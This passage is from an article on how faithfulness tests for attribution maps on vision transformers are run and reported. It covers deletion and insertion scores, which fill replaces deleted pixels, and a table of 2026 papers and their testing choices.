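| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 |
| Random control | 0.512 | 0.512 |

With averaging, Grad-CAM loses most of its lead, and its interval overlaps with the random control's. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of its lead came from information about the class. But the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which may have contributed to the drop.

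A discrepancy in the paper's results for a method called GMAR shows why full reporting matters. One table gives a deletion area of 0.412 and another gives 0.445, apparently for the same test with blocked attention.

They advise blocking patches in the attention when testing transformers, comparing class-specific maps only with each other, and testing maps before clinicians interpret them. They don't accept a plausible map as evidence, because most class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant scans but scored very differently. They acknowledge that the ranking may not hold for a more accurate network. The network was also never trained with blocked patches. Repeating the test on a copy fine-tuned with randomly blocked patches would show whether that matters.

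### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 vary widely in how they delete pixels. The sample in the table is small and not random.

| Paper | Main faithfulness test | What replaces deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| *Learn to Rank* | Deletion and insertion | Black, mean colour and blur, averaged |
| Murphy and Shrestha | Insertion minus deletion | Blur |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | Keeping only the top patches | Each patch's mean colour |
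| Kavak and Wachinger | Deletion and related metrics | Mean colour |
| *H-Sets* | ROAD | Noisy interpolation |
| Trędowicz and colleagues | ROAD | Noisy interpolation |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | ROAD | Noisy interpolation |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Deletion and insertion | Nothing, patches blocked in the attention |

Half of these papers use a simple fill. The other half try to reduce distribution shift, but none of them uses IDSDS, another network fine-tuned on random deletions, or an inpainter for its main scores.

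The choice matters most when a method optimises the score that the test reports. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas. On ViT-B/16, its maps had a deletion area of 0.138. The best competing method had a deletion area of 0.142 but a better insertion area. Training deletes whole grid cells because deleting single pixels would let the maps exploit weaknesses of the classifier. The paper also notes that both scores are sensitive to the fill, and puts its ROAD results in the supplement. *PhaseWin* (2026) searches for the order of 50 image regions that restores the output fastest, and then reports insertion and deletion areas.

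*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses the same two scores to compare networks. It trains classifiers so that their maps stay consistent when the image is flipped or otherwise transformed. On ViT-B/16, the deletion area fell from 0.136 to 0.052 and the insertion area rose from 0.450 to 0.684. These gains may not all come from better maps, because training also changes how a network responds to damaged images. Scoring a random ranking on both networks would show how much of the change is unrelated to the maps.
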